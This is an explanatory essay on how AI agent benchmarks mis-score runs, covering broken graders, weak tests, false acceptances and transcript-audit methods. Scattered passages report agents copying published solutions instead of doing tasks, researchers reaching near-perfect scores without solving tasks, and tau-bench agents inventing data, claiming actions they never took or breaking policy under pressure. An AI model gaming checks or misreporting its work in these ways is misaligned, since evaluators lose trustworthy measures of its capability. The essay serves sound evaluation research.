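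Runs left out of the average can go unnoticed. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so crashes are hard to overlook. Evaluators can relax this setting so that one failed container doesn't end a long evaluation, but they must then check the individual records for errors. An unscored run never stops the evaluation. Inspect counts unscored results, but only after averaging repeated attempts at a task. If an agent passes a task once and its second attempt goes unscored, the default average for the task is 1.0, and the summary shows one scored task and no unscored ones. The unscored attempt is visible only in the records of the separate attempts.

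Retries can also distort a score. Inspect can repeat a run after an error, but it may repeat the agent's work as well as the grading, which gives the agent a second attempt. This is harmless if crashes are random, but if a certain kind of answer makes the checker crash, retries will keep discarding such answers until the agent gives a different kind. Graders do crash in practice, including the one in the security benchmark CVE-Bench. Storing the agent's work and repeating only the grading avoids this bias.

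### When a missing verdict counts as a wrong answer

By contrast, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, count an answer as incorrect if their harness can't find a model judge's verdict on it. They ask the judge to compare each answer with the reference and to include a line in its reply that reads "correct: yes" or "correct: no". They ran most of their tests in Inspect, whose built-in judges would have left answers with no verdict unscored.

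This choice can only lower scores, and it may lower some more than others. In HyperBrowseComp, each model grades its own answers in a fresh conversation. A model that tends to omit the required line when grading would lose points even if its searches were perfect.

The effect was probably small in this case. Aji and colleagues had three other models regrade the same 3,384 stored answers. If unreadable replies had turned many correct answers into failures, the new judges would have marked those answers correct. They changed only 20, 11 and 7 answers from incorrect to correct, and overall accuracy moved by at most 0.8 percentage points. The rule is still a poor choice for longer or more open-ended answers, where judges may be less likely to give a clear yes or no.

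Failed runs had a much larger effect. One test ran OWL, a system in which several copies of a model divide up the work, on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of its 423 runs, 93 stopped before finishing. Aji and colleagues counted these as incorrect and reported 75 correct answers out of 423, or 17.73%. The rate among the 330 completed runs was 22.73%.

Both figures are defensible because they measure different things. Of the 93 failures, 51 were time-outs in a single step of the work, 28 ran out of permitted model calls and four hit the overall time limit. A fail is the right verdict in these cases for somebody who wants to use OWL within those limits, since they would get no answer, but these failures reveal little about whether the underlying model can find the answers. A judge's unreadable reply, however, is not evidence about either the product or the model.

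The completed runs may not be representative, either. Difficult questions probably take more steps and run into limits more often, in which case 22.73% is too high even as an estimate for the model. Had the 93 lost runs finished, the score could have been anywhere from 17.7% (if all had failed) to 39.7% (if all had succeeded). The same model with Google's own search tool answered 134 questions correctly, or 31.68%. To match that, OWL would have needed 59 correct answers from the 93 lost runs, a success rate of 63%, nearly three times its rate on the runs it completed. OWL therefore probably does rank lower, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

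Aji and colleagues recommend reporting how many runs were attempted, scored, unscored, retried and permanently lost. Readers can use these counts to calculate such ranges themselves.

### A missing test program, and tests that hang

A broken check can still produce an ordinary-looking score. With a test suite, the harness usually computes the share of tests that passed, so a test that never ran counts as a failure.

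Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) encountered this repeatedly in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, which compared a single coding agent with one that could delegate work to helpers. On one benchmark, NL2Repo, agents write a Python library from a written specification, and hidden tests check the result. Lyu, Yin and Zhang also graded copies of the code saved while the agents were working.

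The software image used to grade one library, boto, lacked pytest, the program that runs the tests, so all ten runs on this task scored zero at every point in time. Lyu and colleagues added pytest and regraded the 110 saved copies. The three setups' average scores across the benchmark's 30 tasks rose by 2.5, 1.8 and 2.6 points. Multiplying these increases by 30 implies that the agents had passed about 75%, 54% and 78% of boto's tests.

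Giving every setup a zero hid a real difference between them. The boto correction widened the single agent's lead over the setup with cheaper helpers from 1.7 to 2.4 points, but the order of the three setups stayed the same.

Other defects also cost some runs 20 points or more. Lyu and colleagues describe several on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program and hidden tests compare the two versions:

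| Task | What went wrong | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| jsonschema, single agent | The official script stopped at the first failed test | 57.5% | 92.2% |
| skeema, one run with helpers | An undocumented one-hour limit cut off a group of 542 tests | 62.6% | 83.4% |
| broot, one run with helpers | 296 of 538 tests returned no result | 43.5% | 75.5% |

The jsonschema fault came from pytest's "-x" option, which stops the test run after one failure. This is convenient for a programmer who wants to fix problems one at a time, but in a grading script it makes a program with one early fault seem to fail most of its tests.

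It is harder to assign blame when a test hangs. In some broot runs, the agent's program opened a full-screen interface when a test requested its help text. The test waited forever, the harness's per-test time limit couldn't stop it, and the remaining tests in the same process never ran. The agent's program was at fault in one situation, but the agent also lost credit for hundreds of unrelated tests because of the harness. When Lyu and colleagues tried the lost tests one by one, all of them ran.

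The researchers couldn't recover a score for every run this way. On a task called delta, an agent's program passed its output to a viewer that waits for a key press, which hung the harness and left one run without a score. They replaced it with a new run under the same settings. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so they can't know from the replacement what the original would have scored.

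In one case, the official test counts for two NL2Repo libraries, justext and jsonlines, were swapped, so the harness divided each library's number of passed tests by the other's total. With the official counts and the original handling of tests that fail only when the whole suite runs at once, the setup with full-strength helpers would have scored 69.4% instead of 70.6%.

A simple precaution catches some of these faults. Before testing any agent on ProgramBench, Lyu and colleagues graded the original programs with their own scorer and the official one. The two agreed on the 30 tasks that they used, and they skipped three earlier candidates that failed this test. The same precaution would have exposed the boto fault at once, because the original library would also have scored zero. (With pytest in place, it passes 1,009 of 1,014 tests.)

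But a perfect solution can't reveal every fault in a checker. It never triggers an option that stops at the first failed test, and it never hangs the harness. Evaluators also need to grade a deliberately imperfect solution and check that it gets credit for the parts that work. This second test is closer to real use, because agents mostly produce imperfect solutions.

### How common are scoring faults?

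*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview. It studied 57 open-source evaluation harnesses and the problems reported on their GitHub pages up to January 2026. The study used a language model to sort 16,560 relevant reports by cause, and compared the model's labels with human labels.

| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
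| Poor documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or internal state | 17.2% |
| Code that runs but computes a wrong result | 8.3% |
| Changes or outages in outside software and services | 7.6% |
| Incompatible computer, operating system or software version | 5.2% |

The remaining causes include configuration errors and mishandled memory. About one report in twelve concerned a wrong result with no crash. Among reports about the stage where harnesses compute scores, the share was 25.9%, and missing checks accounted for another 22.5%.

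These percentages describe issue reports, not how many published scores are wrong. A typing error in the documentation counts as much as a bug that invalidates a leaderboard, and popular projects contribute more reports. People notice when a feature they need is missing, but they may never notice or report a wrong score that looks plausible, so 8.3% probably understates the problem. The causes also overlap, and two researchers who independently labelled a sample agreed on the cause in 78% of cases.

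The survey helps explain why a harness might lose an image. Only 16 of the 57 harnesses supported agents that act over several steps, while 52 worked with fixed sets of inputs and reference answers. A harness that sends a model one question and stores one reply doesn't need to collect files.

Hugging Face's Evaluate library had the wrong formula for intersection over union, which measures how well the area a model marks in an image matches the correct area. The correct formula divides the overlap between the two areas by the total area they cover together. The code divided the overlap by the correct area alone, which gives a different measure, called recall. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and a model marks 200, including all of those 100. The correct score is 100/200, or 0.5, but the faulty code would give 100/100, or 1.0, and would give the same perfect score if the model marked the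 entire image.

In LM Eval, a widely used harness, a bug gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model near-perfect scores on every summarization task in one benchmark. A user found the bug by comparing the scores with published ones. On a question-answering test in the same harness, another Llama model scored 0.615 when run with one program and 0.070 with another, because the two programs processed the text differently.

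Zhao and colleagues recommend that each stage of a harness check the meaning of what it receives as well as its data type. One of their examples is "output modality matching", which means confirming that a result is an image if the next stage needs one. In the sales-chart example, "The chart is ready" is a valid string, so a check on the data type alone would accept it. A check for an image would stop grading with an error before a fail was recorded.

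Faults between components can be very hard to find. In *Position*, which argues for attaching scope and expiry dates to evaluation scores, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a 3,700-line harness they built to compare agents on machine-learning research. One part was in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict the other had computed, and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Automated tests and inspection of the output missed the bug, and they found it only by searching the database. They don't report how many runs it affected, and this is a single harness.

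The same project also produced a false alarm. Gilda and Gilda suspected the harness because scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result. The limit was real, because the language model always chose the same component for converting text into numbers, and that component could do no better.

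## How does a checker pass work that was not done?

A bug in Gilda and Gilda's harness recorded script failures as successes. False acceptances like these are easier to overlook than false rejections, because a developer whose agent fails has a reason to read the transcript and complain about the checker, while few people investigate a pass.

An audit that reads only failed runs can only raise the score. On tau2-bench, Vaghasiya and colleagues counted eight false rejections and three false acceptances, which together made the agent's score 4.5 percentage points too low. If the experts had read only the failed runs, they would have raised the score by 8/112, or 7.1 points, leaving it 2.7 points too high. If the counts had been reversed, with three false rejections and eight false acceptances, the original score would have been 4.5 points too high, and the same audit would have increased the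 error to 7.1 points.

Checkers pass undone work mainly because the environment already satisfies the check before the agent acts, the tests cover too little of the task, or the agent can get the answer without doing the work.

### Passing tau-bench by doing nothing

In tau-bench, a simulated customer writes to an agent that works for an airline or a shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, the checker applies this rule:

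pass = (final database = expected database) and (the agent's messages contain all required text)

Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the expected database is the same as the starting one. The task also has no required text, so both conditions hold before the agent has read the customer's first message.

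Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns an empty response to every task. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. A working agent can score lower than one that returns empty responses because it can get the impossible tasks wrong. For example, if it gives in and cancels the ticket, the database changes and the run fails.

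Newer models have also scored below the empty agent's 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind HAL, gives results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven fell below that score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30% and GPT-4.1 scored 16%. Faulty answer keys probably account for some of these low scores, since HAL includes a warning about 24 of the tasks.

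These models are still more useful than an agent that does nothing. The empty agent scores 38% by passing the 19 impossible tasks out of 50, but it passes none of the 31 that require some action or answer. An agent that passes 14 of those 31 and only three of the impossible tasks scores lower, at 34%. Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't correct this, because a good agent passes the impossible tasks by refusing properly. A better fix would be to require evidence of the refusal, such as a lookup of the booking and a message telling the customer why a refund isn't possible.

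Repeating the tasks makes an agent that does nothing look even better, because its results never vary. Its chance of passing a task on all k attempts (pass^k) is 38% for any k. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each airline task. GPT-5 had a pass^4 of 44%, Kimi-K2-Thinking 28% and Mistral-Large-3 18%. If their version of the tasks had the same share of impossible requests, the agent that does nothing would have come second.

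Cao and colleagues also found accidental successes caused by the simulated customer, which sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. If the action was forbidden, the database stayed correct, and the run could pass even though the agent had been about to break the policy.

The 38% applies to the original tasks. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), tau3-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the airline's policy unchanged. It isn't always clear which requests are impossible under that policy. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same clause, yet one permits a workaround and the other requires the agent to refuse it.

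### Tests that cover too little

An agent can't pass SWE-bench by doing nothing, because some tests must fail before the fix and succeed after it. But those tests cover only some inputs, so an incomplete fix can pass. In one task, a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python charting library, has to handle missing data. The project's test removes x and y from the same five rows. An IBM agent's patch drops missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. Both columns lose five values in the test, so the patch passes, but a user whose data has gaps only in x gets an error.

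*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) found such cases by having GPT-4o write extra tests. The researchers ran these tests on the project's own fix and on agents' patches that had passed, and two researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. They judged the original tests inadequate for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. OpenAI had helped organize a review of all 500 tasks by 93 software developers before the benchmark's release.

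Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that reads test results from the log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the old version could read a comment as the name of the test. The repair exposed 79 wrong passes and, judging from the totals, the new tests had caught only two of them.

Together, the two corrections removed 169 passes and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents (24.4%) on the December 2024 leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite this as 24% of the top 50 positions and attribute the changes to insufficient tests, but the faulty log reader accounted for nearly half of the removed passes. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 agents changed rank.

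Most scores moved little, but small corrections can change ranks when agents' scores are this close. Amazon's agent was first with 55.0% and devlo's was second with 54.2%. Amazon's lost seven passes and devlo's lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that its added tests made 251 of the 500 tasks stricter and lowered agents' scores by an average of 14.56 points, compared with 0.70 points for UTBoost's tests. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for UTBoost.

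But stricter tests can reject correct patches by demanding details that the task never required. SWE-ABS found 53 tasks where its own tests were too closely fitted to the reference solution, and corrected those tests before reporting the final results. If it missed others, the 14.56 points include some correct patches. The seaborn case is stronger evidence because anyone can check it by running the patch on a column with missing values.

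Adding more inputs doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. KernelBench, the benchmark of code for graphics processors, tests that code on random numbers. Zhu and colleagues discuss a function that subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If all the random inputs are below 2, the correct output is always 0, and code that returns zeros without calculating anything passes. Another task asks for the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to 1. The mean is 1/n for any input, so code that always returns 1/n is correct. No test could reject that code, so the benchmark needs a different task.

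### Answers that the agent can find

A checker that examines only the result can't distinguish an agent that worked out the answer from one that found it. *Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI agents' capabilities, describes several runs in which an agent was supposed to write code for an open-source project but found the human developers' solution on GitHub. Agents working on Cybench tasks have also copied published solutions, and some CORE-Bench tasks allowed similar shortcuts.

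Looking up an existing solution isn't always cheating. Programmers do it constantly, and an agent whose instructions don't forbid it may have done what a user would want. But a pass obtained this way is poor evidence that the agent could have solved the problem itself. METR excluded the affected runs from its analysis, so they counted as neither successes nor failures of programming skill.

An agent can also pass without identifying the right answer, as long as its reply includes it. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that outputs all the data in tau-bench's database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, slightly more than the empty agent, because some tasks require only that certain text appear somewhere in the reply.

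In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. They were looking for weaknesses, so their scores don't measure how often agents pass without doing the work in ordinary runs.

### Passing tests versus being ready to merge

METR mainly studied how far code that passes tests falls short of finished work. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the tests the maintainers wrote for their own solutions. It passed those tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points.

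METR then sampled one run per task and reviewed 15 patches by hand, four of which had passed the tests. The reviewers judged whether a project could merge each patch, that is, add it to its code, without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was ready to merge. A patch could have several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
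| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but the other qualities were about as poor in the patches that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the average time for the original work. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it weren't the original developers.

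Four passing patches is also a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a random four would all fall short about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

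These rejected patches are false acceptances only if they fail to resolve the reported issue, which is what SWE-bench is meant to measure. Its tests are not meant to measure documentation or style. By that standard, only one of the four passing patches in METR's 2025 sample was a false acceptance, because its core function was wrong. An auditor who required patches to be mergeable would count all four as false acceptances.

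Mergeability, meaning whether maintainers would accept a patch, is the right standard if the score is read as the share of a programmer's tasks that an agent can finish alone. At the time of the first study, leading models scored 70–75% on SWE-bench Verified, but METR doubted that they could fully resolve 75% of real issues. The standard also varies between projects. The two in the 2025 study are large and mature and have strict rules, and a small project might accept a patch that they would reject. The agents also had only one try, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work, so METR doesn't interpret its 2026 result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

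A stricter standard is easier to justify on tau-bench, because the agent receives the policy in writing. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check the transcripts for six kinds of fault, including breaking the policy, inventing data and claiming actions the agent hadn't taken. They then withdrew the pass from any run with one or more of these faults.

| Model | Retail: original | Retail: faults excluded | Airline: original | Airline: faults excluded |
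|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the passes disappeared, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and Kimi overtook Mistral in retail. The researchers read all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They don't report checking the passes GPT-5 didn't flag, so it may have missed faults, including in its own runs.

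The method also gives all faults equal weight, so a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden cancellation. Only 24% to 35% of the faults in the flagged airline runs were actions that violated policy. Many of the others were false statements about the policy or the customer's data. A forbidden action clearly makes the pass a false acceptance. A false statement does so only if the agent's job included informing the customer correctly, which is hard to deny for a customer-service agent.

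## How is a checker audited against full transcripts?

To audit a checker, people read the transcripts of some runs, decide for themselves whether the agent did the task, and compare their decisions with the checker's verdicts. They can rarely read every run, so their conclusions depend on which runs they pick and how they label them. For instance, Cao and colleagues report reading only the tau-bench passes that GPT-5 had flagged, so the number of faults GPT-5 missed in the tau-bench runs is unknown.

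### The argument for log analysis

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has studied the records behind it. They use "log analysis" to mean the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced, including the checker's inputs and decisions.

People who rely on a score assume that it reflects what the agent can do, that the capability carries over to real work, and that the agent is safe to use. A pass or fail can't confirm any of these. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error also gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the project.

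Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on 13 models' runs of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks. They looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly, since a faulty answer key can penalize good work. Two model judges then read the transcripts, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine answer keys conflicted with the airline's policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

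When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score roughly doubled because the number of tasks halved. The agents reliably passed about ten tasks either way, since 20.8% of 50 is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability, but the 40.0% fairly describes performance only on the sound tasks. We can't infer from it how the agents would do on repaired versions of the others.

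The judges could also find only false rejections, not false acceptances, because their written instructions told them to stop if a run wasn't marked as a failure. (According to the main text, the judges didn't see the result, which seems to conflict with that instruction.) Missing false acceptances matters on tau-bench, where an agent can pass many airline tasks by doing nothing.

They also looked at the 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. A company choosing between them would want to know about this difference, which the scores don't reveal.

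Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmark design cannot replace reading transcripts, because nobody can foresee every route an agent will take. The agent that upgraded a ticket in order to change the flight is one example. Still, several of the faults described so far were found without transcripts. An agent that returned nothing exposed a fault in tau-bench, and extra tests showed that the seaborn fix was incomplete. Checks like these take little work and should come first. Transcripts are needed to find out how often a checker errs on the work that agents actually produce.

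Kirgis and colleagues argue that it matters how an agent succeeds, because a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut it used may not exist. I find this convincing when people use the score as a forecast, which they nearly always do. Others may feel that any success should count, however the agent got there.

The strongest objection to this kind of audit is that the readers make mistakes too, so the audit also needs checking. Kirgis and colleagues point out that looking for one specific behavior in a transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few runs carefully teaches more than adding a few runs would. Still, readers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed 50 tasks that a team at Amazon had separately reviewed, and the Amazon team had flagged 24 of them as broken. Both teams flagged 20 tasks and both cleared 21. Their agreement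 on 41 tasks is respectable, since chance alone would have produced agreement on about 25, but they disagreed about the other nine.

Some faults also leave no trace in a transcript. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, mention such faults in the scoring code and the test environment. Reading what the agent did would not have revealed the swapped test counts in NL2Repo, for example. Auditors therefore need the answer key and the checker's code as well as the transcripts.

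### The procedure

The auditors begin by writing down what the task asks, working from the instructions the agent received. If they start from the checker's rules, they will reproduce its mistakes. They also have to settle borderline questions in advance, such as whether a patch must be good enough to merge or only has to fix the bug. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading some example runs, and narrowing the question to a list of conditions. Those runs shouldn't count in the results, because the auditors have fitted the conditions to them.

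The auditors then choose which runs to read, and they fix the sampling plan before looking at any of them. They sample passes and fails separately and at random, spread over tasks and agents. They can read a larger share of the suspicious runs if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose an automated search flags 20 of 200 runs. The auditors read all 20 and find 10 faults, then read 30 of the other 180 and find one. Each of those 30 runs represents six of the 180, so the estimate is 10 + 6 = 16 faults in 200 runs, or 8%. Without the correction, they would report 11 faults in 50 runs, or 22%.

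The reviewers should then label the runs without knowing the checker's verdict or, if possible, which model produced each run. A reviewer who knows that a run failed will look for a reason and usually find one. This is another argument for including passes, because hiding the verdicts achieves nothing if every run in the sample is a fail. Seeing other judgments of a run can also bias reviewers. In the main test by Mohl and colleagues, the human reviewers could see the automated scanners' results, which may have increased agreement between the two.

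A reviewer who can't see the verdict doesn't have to decide whether the checker was wrong. The reviewer only decides what happened in the run, and the type of error follows once somebody adds the verdict:

| Reviewer's label | Verdict: pass | Verdict: fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task | Correct pass | False rejection |
| The agent didn't do it, or used a forbidden shortcut | False acceptance | Agent failure |
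| Nobody could do the task as released | Broken task | Broken task |
| The record doesn't settle the matter | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

The last label matters because reviewers without it have to guess, and the results don't distinguish guesses from findings. An agent failure doesn't always mean that the agent lacked the ability. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts. Those fail verdicts were correct, but they don't show whether the agent could have done the tasks.

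Reviewers also need to determine whether each fault changed the result. Mohl and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3, where a 2 is a clear fault with no apparent effect on the evaluation's validity and a 3 is a fault that affects whether runs pass. Only faults rated 3 should be counted when correcting the pass rate.

At least two people should label each run independently and record how often they agreed before discussing anything. A third person can then settle the disagreements. An odd number of votes helps avoid ties.

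The last step is to report an interval with each error rate. The simplest formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down if the reviewers find no errors at all, because the interval then shrinks to a single point, as CORE-Bench's intervals did. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors found, n is the number of runs read, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If no errors are found in 24 runs, the confidence interval is 0% to about 14%.

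### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues carried out much of this procedure in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, but only on failed runs. They used existing public transcripts of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They took 98 failed runs from the collection that Lù and colleagues had assembled and 60 from published runs on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. They chose the runs at random, alternating between agents or application types so that none would dominate. They used eight of the 158 runs to calibrate their labelling guide and audited the other 150.

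GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150 runs, using the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. Each label recorded whether the fail was genuine and, if the agent had failed, the cause. Their labels differed on 74 runs, mostly about the cause. They agreed on whether the fail was genuine in all but 11 runs (92.7% agreement).

Two groups of people then labelled the 74 disputed runs and a random 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, the majority of all four labels decided. Only the two models labelled the remaining 46 runs, so a mistake that both made there would have gone unnoticed.

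| Benchmark | Fails audited | Agent failures | False rejections | Broken tasks | Insufficient evidence | Wrong fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena, web tasks that involve images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench, questions about the open web | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
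| WorkArena, tasks in office software | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. This total combines 10.7% false rejections with 4.7% broken tasks. Only the false rejections deserved a pass. If the five unclear runs were all checker errors or broken tasks, the total would be 18.7%.

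WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. One WebArena task asked the agent to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the checker's answer matching failed it. The AssistantBench checker made no such mistakes in the sample, but agents ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. A more tolerant checker would therefore help on WebArena but not on AssistantBench, whose tasks need a working environment. OSWorld had both problems. Its checker missed alternative solutions, and one task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

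The samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks by error rate. WebArena's 21.7% comes from five misgraded runs, and its Wilson interval goes from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena's sample had no errors, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Dong and colleagues warn against reading these rates as precise estimates.

The overall result is compatible with the finding by Lù and colleagues that the benchmarks' own rules rejected 44% of successful runs, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose agents make 1,000 runs and succeed in 200. A checker with the error rates that Lù and colleagues found would wrongly reject 88 of the successes and record about 866 fails in total. Only about 10% of its fails would be wrong, even though it had rejected 44% of the successes. With more capable agents, the share of fails that are wrong would rise,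 because there would be fewer genuine failures.

I would be cautious about the labels. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the runs they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.59. The share of wrong verdicts among those 104 runs would be 7.7% using only Claude's labels and 20.2% using only one human group's. Neither figure applies to the whole sample, because these runs included every one on which the models disagreed and were therefore unusually contentious. But the figures do show that the choice of reviewer can matter about as much as sampling error, and the published interval covers only sampling error.

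All the annotators also used a guide written for runs the checker had recorded as fails, so they knew its verdict, though they worked independently of one another. Knowing the verdict could make reviewers more likely to agree with the checker if they tend to trust it, or less likely if they came to find fault with it.

To test the effect of incomplete transcripts, Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and had both models label the runs again. GPT-5.5 changed its label on 12 runs and Claude on 13. The number of false rejections detected fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude. An agent's text often doesn't show what was on the screen, so a reviewer who has only the text can miss a success that the checker also missed.

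The most common single cause of the 122 genuine failures, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show no results. Planning errors of all kinds made up 35.2% of the failures, while errors in carrying out a sensible plan, such as clicking the wrong button, made up only 13.9%. The cause labels are less certain than the verdict labels because the two models agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.41).

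Most importantly, Dong and colleagues sampled no passes, as they acknowledge. Their result shows that these checkers reject a good deal of valid work, but it doesn't establish whether the benchmarks' scores are too low, because wrong passes raise scores. Lù and colleagues found that about 16% of the passes from such rules were wrong.

### Correcting the pass rate

An auditor who has sampled both groups can estimate how many runs were really successful:

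valid runs = passes × (1 − share of audited passes found invalid) + fails × share of audited fails found valid

Suppose a benchmark records 120 passes and 80 fails, a pass rate of 60%. The auditors find that 15% of the passes they read were invalid and 10% of the fails were valid. The estimate is

120 × 0.85 + 80 × 0.10 = 102 + 8 = 110 valid runs

The corrected rate is 110/200, or 55%, so the original score of 120/200 was five points too high. If the auditors had read only the failed runs, they would have added the 8 valid ones to the original 120 passes and reported 128/200, or 64%. That score would have been nine points too high even if they had labeled every run they read correctly.

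Runs on broken tasks need separate treatment because they are neither valid successes nor evidence of failure. If another 5% of the fails came from broken tasks, four runs would drop out of the total, and the rate would be 110/196, or 56%. As with the lost images, this score for the working tasks equals the score for the full benchmark only if the agent would have done equally well on the broken tasks had they worked.

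The corrected rate also has its own uncertainty. Suppose the auditors read 40 passes and found 6 invalid, and read 40 fails and found 4 valid. Let a and b be those two error shares, 0.15 and 0.10. The square of the standard error is approximately

(120/200)² · a(1 − a)/40 · (1 − 40/120) + (80/200)² · b(1 − b)/40 · (1 − 40/80)

The last factor in each half accounts for the runs the auditors have already read, which no longer add sampling uncertainty. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the 55% estimate runs from roughly 49% to 61%, which includes the original 60%. Even after reading 80 of the 200 transcripts, the auditors couldn't be confident that the original score was too high. They would have good reason to keep reading and to concentrate on the passes, which contribute about four-fifths of the uncertainty in this example.

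These error shares apply only to the agent whose runs were sampled. An agent that writes long answers may get more false rejections than one that writes short answers, and an agent that takes shortcuts will get more false acceptances. Comparing agents therefore requires sampling runs from each.

### How many transcripts are enough?

Auditors sometimes read a sample and find no errors. What that rules out depends on how many runs they read and how good they are at spotting faults. Let r be the true share of faulty runs and s the reviewer's sensitivity, meaning the share of faulty runs that the reviewer recognizes. The chance of finding a fault in one randomly chosen run is r · s, so the chance of finding none in n runs is

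(1 − r · s)ⁿ

To rule out a fault rate of 5% with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05 when r is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05 · s)

| Reviewer's sensitivity | Clean runs needed to rule out 5% | Clean runs needed to rule out 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 119 |
| 80% | 74 | 149 |
| 50% | 119 | 239 |

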